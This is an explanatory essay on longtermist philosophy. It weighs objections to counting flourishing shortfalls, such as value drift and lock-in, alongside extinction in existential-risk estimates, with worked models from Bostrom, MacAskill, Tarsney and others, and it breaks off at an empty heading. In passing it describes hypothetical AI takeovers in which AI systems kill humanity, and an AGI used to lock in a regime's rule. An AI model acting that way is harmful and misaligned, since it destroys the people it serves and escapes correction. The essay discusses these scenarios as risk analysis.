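# Objections to Counting Flourishing Shortfalls Alongside Extinction in Risk Estimates

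## Two kinds of loss and the case for counting them together

Longtermism is the view that the effects of present choices on the far future matter a great deal morally or, in its strong form, more than anything else about those choices. When longtermists ask what could go most badly wrong for humanity, their usual first answer is extinction. The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic reason in 1984. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war also prevents everything people might have gone on to do. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the first war. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) quotes the passage and gives a rough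 estimate of how many future lives would be missing. If Earth stayed habitable for another billion years and could support a billion people at a time, at least 10^16 lives would lie ahead, even without space settlement.

If the worst thing about extinction is the value that then never comes to exist, a future in which people survive but nearly all of that value still never comes to exist loses about as much. Some longtermists accept this and want to rank such futures beside extinction when they list or estimate the gravest risks. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, makes the fullest recent case for treating the two losses as comparable priorities. William MacAskill is a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Critics disagree about where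 the comparison goes wrong, and the dispute is confusing partly because it mixes three questions: how bad a disappointing future would be, whether anyone can act on it, and whether it belongs in the same risk estimate as extinction.

### Extinction, catastrophe and shortfall

Human extinction is the end of the human lineage, including descendants and uploads (human minds running on computers). An engineered virus that killed every person would cause it. Total extinction is the end of all Earth-originating intelligent life, including AI successors. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gives a far-fetched example in which a physics experiment tips the vacuum of space into a lower energy state and a bubble of destruction spreads outward at the speed of light.

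Human extinction might not end civilisation on Earth. AI systems might kill every human and build a civilisation of their own, or another species might evolve intelligence in the hundreds of millions of years that remain. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Philip Trammell, puts the chance of a successor civilisation above 50% if only *Homo sapiens* died out. Bostrom was more doubtful in 2013, arguing that many catastrophes that killed us would also kill the great apes, and that an intelligent successor species might lack the qualities that make a civilisation worth having.

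Existential catastrophe is a broader term still. Bostrom's 2013 definition says an existential risk threatens either to end intelligent life from Earth too early or to cause "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". An existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord defines the catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* sets beside Bostrom's definition. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord distinguishes extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and an unrecoverable dystopia, "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". A global totalitarian regime that never falls would be such a dystopia. The exact definition of existential catastrophe remains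 open, and Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys the candidates.

Value drift is gradual change in what future agents care about, including change driven by competition and selection, and it may erode what is worth having. Over many generations, our descendants might stop caring about friendship or beauty because those who cared were outcompeted by those who did not. Nobody would die early, and there would be no identifiable year in which things went wrong. Drift can also be good, as when the conviction that slavery is wrong slowly spread.

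A flourishing shortfall is the gap in value between a future in which civilisation survives and the best future it could feasibly have reached. Even a world that looks splendid can have one. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), another Forethought paper, describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy and free people on an Earth where the natural environment has recovered. If far better uses of the universe were within reach, that world would still lack almost all the value it could have had. This is hard to grasp intuitively, so Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* uses the example of Cockaigne, the medieval land of plenty where no one ages and food never runs out. A medieval peasant would probably take a rich country today for Cockaigne, but nobody who lives in one thinks it is close to perfect.

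Shortfalls and existential catastrophes overlap. A permanent shortfall that takes nearly all of humanity's potential is an existential catastrophe by definition; Ord requires that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". A permanent shortfall of a third would not qualify, and Convergence Analysis would class it as a trajectory change, meaning a lasting change in how good the future is given that civilisation survives. It therefore matters a good deal whether a proposal to count "shortfalls" alongside extinction covers all of them or only the near-total ones, which the standard definitions already include.

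### Bostrom's whimpers

Near-total loss has counted as an existential risk since Bostrom introduced the category in a 2002 paper. He sorted the possible disasters into four types. In a bang, intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", his word for a civilisation with vastly greater capacities than ours. In a shriek, posthumanity arrives but achieves only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable, perhaps because one uploaded mind or one small group has imposed its own preferences. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation develops in a way that gradually and irrevocably leads to the loss of nearly everything we value.

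One of the two whimpers that Bostrom thought reasonably probable is the erosion of our core values by evolutionary development. Though the process is slow, he called it a weighty concern for long-term strategy because choices made fairly soon might set civilisation on a track it could not leave. Later writers call entry into such a state lock-in.

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes how competition could do this even to a civilisation that keeps growing richer and cleverer. Couples in rich countries have fewer children than they could support, and human reproduction is slow in any case, so economic growth has outrun population growth and left room for leisure. But uploaded minds that can copy themselves might double their numbers in days, and without limits on copying, average income would fall towards subsistence. Anyone who spent resources on something unproductive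 would then be at a disadvantage.

Bostrom describes two ways this might end. In one, uploads find it cheaper to outsource their arithmetic, then their command of language, then their personal decisions to specialised mental modules. Those who insist on keeping a whole mind are outcompeted. The result is an intricate and very wealthy society with no conscious beings to enjoy it. In the other, consciousness survives, but love, humour, art and play give way to repetitive work because the work pays better. Bostrom doubts that play would persist as a costly signal of fitness, the way the peacock's tail does. Uploads do not need to attract mates, an auditor could certify their qualities at lower cost, and many costly signals, such as the ceremonial destruction of wealth, have no value in themselves.

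Bostrom then separates two senses of "outcompeted". *Eudaemonic* agents, those who still have conscious lives and enjoy things for their own sake, might lose their resources and die out. Or they could keep their numbers and everything they own, while their share of the whole shrinks towards nothing because other agents take all the new space and energy. He regards the shrinking share as a disaster too, even though nobody we care about has died or become poorer and the entire loss is lost opportunity. This is about as pure a case of a flourishing shortfall as possible, and a reader who isn't alarmed by it has found one of the main objections to counting shortfalls at all.

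As a remedy, Bostrom proposes a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, which could tax or restrict the non-eudaemonic agents. A smaller power that tried the same policy would fall behind its rivals. He is arguing against the belief that evolution can be trusted to keep producing better things, and he does not predict either outcome. The scenarios show how a thriving civilisation could lose what matters, but they give no reason to think that loss likely.

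By 2013 Bostrom had rearranged the scheme into human extinction (the end of all Earth-originating intelligent life, called total extinction here), permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. Disappointing futures fall under flawed realization, in which humanity reaches the peak of its technology but permanently captures only a small part of the possible value. He wrote that the classes other than extinction are "of comparable seriousness". He also restated his rule of thumb, Maxipok, under which altruists should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe of any class.

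### The Surviving and Flourishing model

MacAskill objects to Maxipok because the rule is based only on the probability of existential catastrophe. A future can avoid catastrophe and still be worth a small fraction of what it might have been, and Maxipok doesn't count that loss. He and Trammell compare the two problems using a two-factor model.

They set the value of total extinction at 0 and the value of a best feasible future at 1, where "best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well one thinks things could go. S, for Surviving, is the probability that nothing happens this century to all but guarantee a future of near-zero value. F, for Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if civilisation does survive. Futures that fail the survival test contribute roughly nothing. The model also assumes that no present action changes the odds of surviving in later centuries, so those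 odds drop out of the comparison. That leaves

expected value of the future ≈ S × F.

For illustration, MacAskill puts S at 80% and F at 10%, figures he describes as close to his own views. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best feasible value. Eliminating the survival risk alone would raise S to 100% and the future's value to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Eliminating the shortfall in F instead would raise the future's value to 80%, a gain of 72 percentage points, which is 36 times as large. On these numbers, raising F from 10% to 12.5% does as much good as eliminating all survival risk this century.

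Other inputs give very different ratios, as the table shows for the values that MacAskill and Trammell consider.

| S | F | Gain from ending survival risk | Gain from ending the shortfall | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |

Ending the shortfall gains S(1 − F), and ending the survival risk gains (1 − S)F. The ratio of the first gain to the second is the odds of surviving, S/(1 − S), times the odds against flourishing, (1 − F)/F, which comes to 4 × 9 = 36 in the main example. The ratio exceeds 1 whenever S is larger than F. Forethought concedes that the argument fails for anyone with a very high "p(doom)", or probability of catastrophe. With F at 10%, the chance of catastrophe would have to pass 90% before survival became the bigger problem. Most people who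 estimate this chance put it far below 90%, so the argument depends mainly on F.

The figure of 36 is easy to misread for two reasons. First, S does not measure the chance of avoiding extinction, since an AI takeover that left humans alive in a worthless future would count as a failure to survive. Second, MacAskill and Trammell draw the line at 0.1 percentage points from zero, so a civilisation stuck forever at 1% of its potential counts as having survived, although Ord and Bostrom would very probably call it an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Trammell therefore count under F some losses that the older literature counts as catastrophes, which makes the shortfall look larger relative to the risk to survival than it would under the older definition.

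The other is that the two gains do not sum to the gain from solving both problems. Solving both would lift the future from 8% to 100%, a gain of 92%, whereas the separate gains of 2% and 72% total only 74%. The remaining 18% comes only from solving both. Ending the survival risk adds just 2% largely because the example assumes that the future would be poor even if we survived. If the shortfall had already been dealt with, ending the survival risk would add 20%.

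Forethought has a further argument for valuing survival work less, which is that a world that needs saving is probably badly run. Suppose the world is equally likely to be in a good state, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or a bad state, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. The averages are still 10% and 20%. But if someone's intervention averted a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world was in the bad state, and the expected value of the future they saved is only 1.9%. The reasoning seems right, but the size of the effect comes entirely from the invented numbers, and MacAskill and Trammell mention a possible correlation that would have the opposite effect.

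Where effort should go depends on neglect and difficulty as well as scale. MacAskill and Trammell guess that, compared with extinction risk, the shortfall in flourishing is on the order of 100 times larger as a problem, 10 to 100 times more neglected, and 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. They think it is more neglected because most people badly want not to die. At the value the US government places on a statistical life, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to remove a 0.1-percentage-point risk of a catastrophe that killed them all. There is no comparable demand for preventing a subtle moral mistake thousands of years from now. If neglect and difficulty cancel out, as they suggest, flourishing should come out ahead by a factor of about 100. Yet they conclude only that it is "at least in the same ballpark of priority". The gap between the arithmetic and the conclusion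 suggests that they have little trust in their guess about difficulty, which MacAskill names as the strongest argument against his own position.

### The argument in six premises

Nobody in this literature presents the case for joint ranking as a formal argument, but it depends on something like the following six claims, and each main objection is a denial of one of them.

1. The shortfall is large: a civilisation that survives will probably realise only a small part of the value it could have reached. The objection that a shortfall has no agreed baseline denies that anyone can establish this.
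2. The shortfall lasts, because later generations will be unable to undo it. The objection that people can correct value drift, as they cannot correct extinction, denies this.
3. The shortfall is a real loss, even if no one is ever worse off for it. The person-affecting view, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, denies this.
4. The shortfall will not correct itself, since future people will not arrive at good values merely by being left to get on with things. The objection that good values come by default denies this.
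5. People alive now can do something about the shortfall. The objection that the long-run course of civilisation is too hard to steer denies this.
6. The shortfall fits on the same scale as extinction, so that one number can cover both. The objection that mixed totals permit no meaningful comparison denies this.

The claims about lasting and about self-correction are closely related. To repair a bad course, later people would need both the power to do it and values that led them to use that power. A stable dictatorship might have the power to improve the future but no wish to do so.

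### What "ranking alongside" can mean

Not every version of the conclusion needs all six premises, because "ranking alongside extinction" has at least three meanings.

Counting the two losses together can mean that a flourishing shortfall, if it came about, would be about as bad as extinction. Bostrom's phrase "of comparable seriousness" makes this kind of claim. The shortfall must be nearly total, lasting and a real loss, but the claim doesn't depend on whether anyone can do anything about it. A loss can therefore be this bad without being a priority. In Bostrom's scheme, for example, subsequent ruination, in which a mature and well-founded civilisation later goes to ruin, is a full existential catastrophe. Bostrom says that for practical purposes we need not worry about it, since the only way we can affect it now is by getting civilisation to maturity in good order.

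Counting the two losses together can also mean giving them equal priority for effort, which is MacAskill's claim. Priority depends on how much difference the next hour or dollar makes, so a loss can deserve equal effort without being equally bad. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its authoritarian habits would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. In expectation, the future is worth 99% of its full value without the government and 95% with it. Maxipok wrongly favours the government here, even though losing a twentieth of the future's value is not as bad as losing all of it. Bostrom's defence of a single catastrophe category relies on such middling cases being rare, with likely futures either very good or very bad.

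Counting the two losses together can also mean including both in one total. A risk tally is a published list or total of probabilities for the worst outcomes facing humanity. In 2002, Bostrom described how to make one by assigning a probability to each way of failing, adding them up, and subtracting the sum from one to get the chance of success. Under that method, an evolutionary whimper and a nuclear war go into the same sum. Including the whimper requires a rule for how far a future must fall short to count as a failure, but it doesn't require that anyone can prevent the whimper.

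MacAskill gives no such rule, and his argument doesn't need one. In his model, the risk to survival is a probability and the shortfall is a fraction of value, and he multiplies the two factors instead of adding the shortfall to the risk. Someone could accept the whole 36-times calculation, move half their money from preventing pandemics to improving the long-run future, and still think that a published figure for the chance of catastrophe should exclude ordinary shortfalls.

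## Whether value drift can be corrected when extinction cannot

After value drift, people, or their uploads and AI successors, may one day notice that something has gone wrong and correct it, whereas extinction leaves nobody to undo it. A given chance of drift should therefore weigh less than an equal chance of extinction, even if a drifted future would be nearly worthless while it lasted. This objection is appealing partly because it requires no unusual ethical view.

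The argument is that extinction ends all chance of recovery, value drift preserves some chance, and a loss people might recover from counts for less than one they can't. The third claim is clearly right, but it doesn't establish how much less. The first two are less certain than they seem, because human extinction might not leave the universe empty and later generations might not want to reverse the drift.

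### What a chance of correction is worth

A simple model puts a size on the discount:

expected loss from drift = p × L × (1 − c).

Here p is the probability of drift, L is the share of the future's value that would be lost if the drift were never corrected, and c is the chance that somebody eventually corrects it. In the objection, L is 1 and c is 0 for extinction, so the expected loss equals the probability of extinction.

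Suppose, using invented numbers, that value drift has a 20% probability and would eliminate 60% of the future's value, while extinction has a 1% probability. If drift cannot be corrected, its expected loss is 12% of the future's value, twelve times that of extinction. With a 50% chance of correction, the expected loss from drift is 6%. If c is the probability of correction, drift has the smaller expected loss only when 0.12 × (1 − c) < 0.01, meaning c is above about 92%. This threshold changes considerably with the inputs.

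| Chance of drift | Share of value lost | Chance of extinction | Correction needed for drift to be the smaller loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 1% | above 92% |
| 20% | 60% | 5% | above 58% |
| 20% | 10% | 1% | above 50% |
| 5% | 60% | 1% | above 67% |
| 2% | 40% | 1% | none |

The possibility of correcting value drift reduces how much weight it should get alongside extinction, but doesn't by itself justify leaving it out. For example, if a risk estimate counts only permanent losses, a 20% chance of drift with a 92% chance of correction still counts as a 1.6% chance of permanent drift. Excluding drift altogether requires arguing that correction is close to certain, or that drift was never likely or harmful enough to matter.

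In the model, drift that people later correct causes no loss. This is nearly true over a long enough future, since a bad period of 10,000 years is only one part in 100,000 of a billion-year future. But the approximation can fail if the damage is concentrated. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all in torment, and then dies, after which the world returns to normal. If the victims outnumber everyone expected to live after 2200, the loss could rival that from extinction even though the world recovers fully. Greaves calls the case unrealistic, and uses it to explain why one might restrict the term "existential catastrophe" to permanent losses.

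### Keeping the choice open

Economists have studied a related idea called option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. *Option value*, an introductory guide from the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the term to B. A. Weisbrod in 1964. It credits quasi-option value, the version relevant here, to Arrow and Fisher (1974), Henry (1974) and, later, Hanemann.

Suppose a government could dam a valley today for a benefit of 5. Next year a survey will reveal whether the untouched valley is worth 8 or nothing, with equal odds. If the government ignored the survey, it would value conservation at 4 and build the dam. But it could wait, then keep the valley if it proved valuable and build the dam if it didn't, for an average of 6.5. The difference between 6.5 and 4 is the quasi-option value of conservation. A positive quasi-option value doesn't always make waiting the better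 choice, as *Option value* points out. If a dam built next year would be worth only 1, waiting would be worth 4.5 on average, which is more than 4 but less than the 5 from building now.

Applied to humanity, the argument favours survival. People who doubt that the future will be good can still want civilisation to continue, because wiser descendants could decide what to do, and extinction would remove that option. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, examine a narrow form of the argument, in which later generations can choose not to settle space if they see that settlement would do more harm than good.

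Brauner and Grosse-Holz find this argument weaker than one might expect. To improve on a decision made today about settling space, later generations would need better values than ours or a better understanding of what settlement would be like. They would also have to act on what they knew, against strong economic incentives, and coordinate well enough that no single group settled space anyway. The option of deciding later is worth something only if they meet all of these conditions. And descendants good enough to refrain from settling space for moral reasons would probably have settled it fairly decently. When Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled this, with a 90% interval for the value of the future running from −0.9 to 0.9 in arbitrary units, the option was worth 0.07.

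Correcting value drift is less drastic than giving up space, and people might do it piecemeal. But both require someone to see the mistake, want to fix it, and be able to fix it.

### When nobody wants to go back

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* argues that a civilisation heading for suffering on an astronomical scale (an s-risk) probably wouldn't choose to stop. Its inhabitants are unlikely to have the ability or the wish to reflect carefully and coordinate: "If they did, why would these worlds be so dystopian?" The essay quotes the researcher Lukas Gloor, who thinks that leaving the problem to posterity helps "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed", when careful altruists are already in charge. Gloor still thinks that option value raises the importance of preventing extinction quite a bit, though not overwhelmingly.

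A flourishing shortfall needn't involve any suffering, so only part of this carries over. A rich and peaceful civilisation has the leisure to reflect, and perhaps the institutions to act on its conclusions, but it may have no reason to think anything is wrong. Victims of a tyranny usually want it to end. Bostrom's uploads, who outsource their minds piece by piece, would have no such complaint, and by the end none of them might be conscious. A reader who commented on the essay imagines AI systems that want to fill the universe with paperclips and pause for a long period of reflection, in which they debate whether the paperclips should be green or blue. This reflection wouldn't reassure anyone who doesn't share their goal, because it leaves the goal itself unquestioned.

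This reply is strong against drift that is complete but much weaker against drift that has just begun. Values rarely change everywhere at once, and while they are changing, many people still hold the old ones and can argue for them. Using a single number for c hides this difference and can bias the comparison with extinction.

Suppose that the 20% chance of drift consists of a 15% chance of mild drift and a 5% chance of severe drift. Mild drift would take half the future's value, but people always correct it. Severe drift would take 90%, and people correct it 70% of the time. The average loss is still 60%, and the average chance of correction is 92.5%, just above the threshold in the main example. Putting these averages into the formula gives an expected loss of 0.9%, slightly less than extinction's 1%. But all of the lasting loss comes from severe drift, so the expected loss is actually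 5% × 90% × 30%, or 1.35%, which is more than extinction's. If the worst drift is also the hardest to correct, as the essay gives reason to expect, using an average chance of correction understates the expected loss from drift.

### How bad values could become permanent

History seems to support the objection, since no regime or moral code has lasted anything like a million years. MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) argues that the past is a poor guide because the things that kept societies changing may soon disappear. Rulers die, they can't fix the next generation's values, and they can't build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes after their death. MacAskill thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, could remove all three limits.

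The most detailed mechanism comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, a study by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman that MacAskill summarises. Suppose that one power dominates the world after AGI arrives and wants its constitution to last. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It gives that AGI control over the police and the army, which by then consist largely of AI systems and robots, and has it stop anyone from building disloyal AI systems or robots. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so no single disaster can destroy them all. As the working AGI learns and changes, the original copy checks that the working AGI's goals are still the same. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means. Two rival powers could bind themselves in the same way by treaty if each could verify what the other's machines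 were built to do.

Other mechanisms work on the population. An uploaded Stalin could have staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A government that designed its citizens could make them loyal, so it wouldn't need to spy on them. People might also edit their own minds, and a zealot could choose a faith that no evidence would change. Even without these technologies, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, points out that automated armies and bureaucracies would let a leader rely on far fewer human supporters.

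Space settlement could make the division of power between groups permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that a group holding a star system could defend it against a much richer attacker, because targets are hard to hit across light-years and the defenders could put up dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If that's right, whoever claims a star system first can keep it, along with whatever they value. Forethought estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's output would launch small probes at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and every other galaxy they can reach, so the claiming could start soon after AGI.

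These mechanisms cause lock-in, which stops values from changing, so they are distinct from drift. The danger is that values might drift for a generation or two before the technology arrives and preserves whatever people happen to care about at the time. If it arrived while people's values were good, it would protect them from later drift. Correcting competitive drift poses a further difficulty because it would require an authority like Bostrom's singleton, which is also the most likely source of lock-in.

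A regime wouldn't need all this machinery from the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which leaders secure power for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. If each doubling succeeds with a probability of 95%, the regime has a 60% chance of lasting 10,000 years and a 25% chance of lasting a billion, because reaching a billion years takes only 27 doublings. But this assumes that the yearly risk of collapse halves every time the period doubles, which no government has come close to achieving.

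The likelihood of lock-in remains a matter of judgement. *Beyond Existential Risk* estimates that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Forethought expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future will be, mostly through routes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Neither estimate comes from a checkable calculation. Holden Karnofsky, who made lock-in part of his case that this may be the most important century in history, concedes in *Weak point in most important century lock-in* that his main treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy", though he still finds the idea plausible. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that ruled Earth's civilisation for ages would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so lock-in would not last "forever". That is a fair objection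 to the word "forever", but a billion years of loss is still enough to rank beside extinction.

A deeper doubt is whether an agent's goals can stay fixed as its understanding of the world grows. A constitution might protect "persons", and a thousand years later a court might have to decide whether two merged minds are one person or two. Reloading the original AGI doesn't avoid the problem, because it never considered the question either and would have to make a fresh judgement. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives some reason to expect such judgements to vary. According to the paper, living things have many partly inconsistent values that different situations trigger, which keeps them from pursuing any one value to extremes. Large language models learn from texts that express diverse human values, and their answers also seem to imply different values depending on the prompt.

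If the enforcers of a future constitution resembled such models, its text could survive for a million years while its meaning changed. That would weaken the case for perfect lock-in. It would support the objection less, because the objection requires values to improve, and a new reading of "person" could just as easily exclude people as include them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition of lock-in also allows for change. They count a feature as locked in when far fewer outcomes remain likely than before, and a civilisation that keeps reinterpreting a cruel constitution may have very little chance of arriving at a kind one.

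### Whether everything short of extinction washes out

A stronger version of the objection holds that only extinction has permanent effects, and that the effects of dictatorships, wars and changes in moral outlook all eventually fade. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this persistence scepticism. If it is true, any shortfall caused by present choices is temporary almost by definition.

However, change alone doesn't make an effect fade. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, imagines that the quality of a society's values follows an unbiased random walk, moving a step up or a step down with equal probability in each period. Pushing it one step in either direction today shifts its expected position by one step in that direction at every later time. For the effect to fade, something must pull values back towards a long-run average. If they returned just 1% of the way each century,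 less than a hundredth of 1% of the original push would remain after 100,000 years. So the sceptic has to argue that something pulls values back, not just that history is turbulent. Whether the long-run average would be good is a separate question.

Persistence scepticism is also a problem for anyone who wants to keep the usual list of existential risks and leave out shortfalls. It supports only a narrower rule than Maxipok, which *Beyond Existential Risk* calls Max-PS and which says to maximise the probability that human-originating civilisation survives. Maxipok also covers stable dictatorships and AI takeovers that leave a civilisation running, and on the sceptic's view the effects of those fade too. An AI that killed every human and built its own society would count as a continuation of human-originating civilisation, so Max-PS gives no reason to work on AI alignment, even though unaligned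 AI is at the top of Ord's list of risks. Anyone who thinks such a takeover would be a lasting disaster has to believe that the AI's civilisation would be worse than ours and that the difference would last. MacAskill sees no strong reason to hold a view about that while holding none about whether American or Chinese dominance would make a better future.

Tarsney's paper treats persistence quantitatively. It considers strategies for moving the world into a better state in the hope that it will stay there. The value of such a strategy depends on how much better that state is, how much the action raises the chance of reaching it, how long it would last, and how long the worse state would otherwise have lasted. Preventing extinction scores well on the last factor because a world without a civilisation tends to stay that way. Preventing value drift scores lower if the members of a drifted civilisation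 can change their minds.

The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* compares spending $1 million on public health in poor countries, for an expected 10,000 extra years of healthy life, with spending it on pandemic research that might prevent an existential catastrophe. What Tarsney calls exogenous nullifying events could later wipe out the difference the research money made. A negative event puts the world into the bad state even if the research succeeded, as when civilisation survives this century's pandemic but dies in another disaster a thousand years later. A positive event puts the world into the good state even if the catastrophe happened, as when a new civilisation arises after the old one has gone.

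Stripped to its core, the model says that the expected gain is

q × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt,

where q is the increase in the chance of reaching the better state, v(t) is how much better that state is in year t, and r is the yearly rate of nullifying events. The exponential term is the chance that no such event has happened yet. Tarsney works through two cases. In the steady-state model humanity stays on Earth and stops growing, so v is constant and the gain is qv/r. In the cubic growth model humanity spreads through space, so the resources within reach, and with them v, grow with the cube of time. If v is simply k × t³, the gain is 6qk/r⁴. Making nullifying events ten times rarer therefore multiplies the gain by 10 in the steady state and by 10,000 under cubic growth.

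Suppose that civilisation produces 10 billion healthy years of life each year and that a nullifying event happens once in 100,000 years on average. In the steady state, survival is worth 10^15 healthy years. The pandemic research beats the public health programme if it raises the chance of survival by more than one in 100 billion. If nullifying events came once in 1,000 years, the required increase would be 100 times as large, though still only one in a billion.

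Tarsney's results are mixed, although he chooses empirical assumptions that are unfavourable to longtermism. For someone who simply maximises expected value, the case for trying to influence the far future looks robust. On some plausible views of the world, however, it depends heavily on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. For example, suppose someone is 99% sure that nullifying events come once in 1,000 years and gives a 1% chance to their coming once in a billion years. Under the steady-state formula, more than 99.9% of the expected value comes from the 1% possibility.

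A commenter in the forum discussion *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism (Tarsney, 2020)* took the paper's model as a reason to give non-extinction existential risks slightly less priority. The direction of that adjustment seems about right. If people typically recovered from drift in 10,000 years, and a successor species took 100 million years to replace an extinct civilisation, drift would last one ten-thousandth as long as the gap after extinction. But if even 1% of drifted futures lasted as long as that gap, the average duration of drift would be about one hundredth of it. Those few cases of lock-in would account for nearly all the expected loss, so the typical recovery time hardly matters.

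### Degrees of irreversibility

Greaves shows that the mere possibility of recovery is not enough to make a loss reversible. Physics doesn't strictly rule out a quantum fluctuation that restores an extinct humanity down to the last atom, so by that test even extinction would be reversible. Any claim that drift is reversible and extinction is not therefore has to rest on a different test.

Greaves's more realistic case is a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, but has around a 1% chance of being overthrown. She thinks the takeover should still count as an existential catastrophe. If rebels do win, one can call their victory an existential *eucatastrophe*, an event as good as a catastrophe is bad, but avoiding the takeover would still have been worth almost any sacrifice. In the correction model, c is 1% in this case, which reduces the expected loss by 1%.

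A second case separates the chance of correction from people's beliefs about it. In the secret lock-in, a dictatorship takes over the world and a resistance movement forms. People reasonably hope to bring the regime down within their lifetimes, but powerful AI has made it permanent, and only the inner circle knows. Greaves uses the case to argue that the catastrophe happens at the takeover, even if nobody ever discovers the truth. The case also shows a difficulty in estimating c, because a society about to correct itself would have active reformers and a widespread belief that things can still change, but so does this one. How the regime keeps its power would be better evidence.

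Human extinction is less final than the objection implies. MacAskill thinks a successor species is more likely than not, and Forethought estimates a roughly 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos if nothing on Earth did. If both chances are 50%, there is only a 25% chance that neither happens. If the replacements were as good as we would have been, the expected loss from extinction would be about 75% smaller than if nothing could replace us.

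In the main example, where the chance of extinction is 1%, that cuts the expected loss from extinction to 0.25%. Drift is then the smaller expected loss only if correction is more than about 98% likely, up from 92%. If the replacements were only half as good as a human civilisation, the threshold would be about 95%. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect them to be worse by our standards, because what we would value on reflection probably depends partly on human culture and the structure of human brains.

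AI successors further blur the contrast between extinction and value drift. If AI systems killed everyone and carried civilisation on, the size of the loss would depend on what those systems were like and what they cared about. Greaves notes that even AI without feelings might create large numbers of other beings with good lives. This case raises the same questions as value drift about how large the loss would be and whether it could be corrected, although a tally of extinction risks would count it in full.

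Total extinction comes closest to being impossible to correct, because it leaves no successor from Earth, but aliens might still settle the space that Earth's civilisation would have used. A civilisation whose values had drifted could keep aliens out if it had already spread through that space. If star systems are as easy to defend as MacAskill suspects, it could keep them out for as long as it lasted.

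## What person-affecting views say about unrealised potential

The case for discounting losses that people might later correct assumes that there is a loss. The common-sense utopia falls short mainly because trillions more people could have lived around other stars, but it is hard to say who has lost anything as a result. The hundred billion people in the utopia are doing wonderfully, and the trillions who might have lived elsewhere don't exist, so they aren't missing anything. If an outcome can be worse only by being worse for someone, as person-affecting views hold, then most of this shortfall is not a loss, and ranking it beside the deaths of eight billion people looks like a mistake.

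The person-affecting objection depends on a contested ethical theory. Different versions of the theory agree about some kinds of shortfall and disagree about others.

### Happy lives and miserable lives

According to totalism, the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it, so a new happy life adds as much as an equal benefit to someone who already exists. In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) defends giving new people full weight and sets out the opposing argument, which he traces to Jan Narveson in 1967. Its first premise is that one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone. Its second is that existing can't be better for a person than never existing, because if she had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom that was worse. It follows that a couple who decide against having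 a happy child don't make the world worse if the decision makes no difference to anyone else. Philosophers call this view neutrality about adding happy lives.

The first premise has some appeal outside population ethics. Suppose a government makes everyone equal by impoverishing the rich, without helping the poor. Many people think this is no improvement in any respect, and the premise explains why.

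The same two premises also imply that adding miserable lives is neutral. Beckstead borrows an example from Parfit in which a woman knows that any child she conceives now will live for a few years in pain that no one can fully relieve. By the reasoning above, never existing wouldn't have been better for the child, so conceiving it makes nothing worse. Hardly anyone can accept that, so most defenders of person-affecting views adopt the asymmetry. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) states it for a choice between creating no one and creating some extra people, with no effect on anybody else. We ought not to create the extra people if they would certainly have bad lives, and we may create them, but don't have to, if they would certainly have good ones.

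The asymmetry matches what many people believe about having children, but it is difficult to justify. One defence is that a miserable child would be a victim with a complaint, while a happy child who never exists has no complaint. Beckstead replies that a happy child who does exist is a beneficiary, and he sees no reason to count victims but not beneficiaries. He concedes that person-affecting views do better in other cases. A philanthropist could pay for operations that restore the sight of ten blind people, or pay couples to have ten children they would not otherwise have had. Most people would help the blind, but a totalist has some reason to prefer creating the children, who would gain sight and everything else in a good life.

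### The non-identity problem

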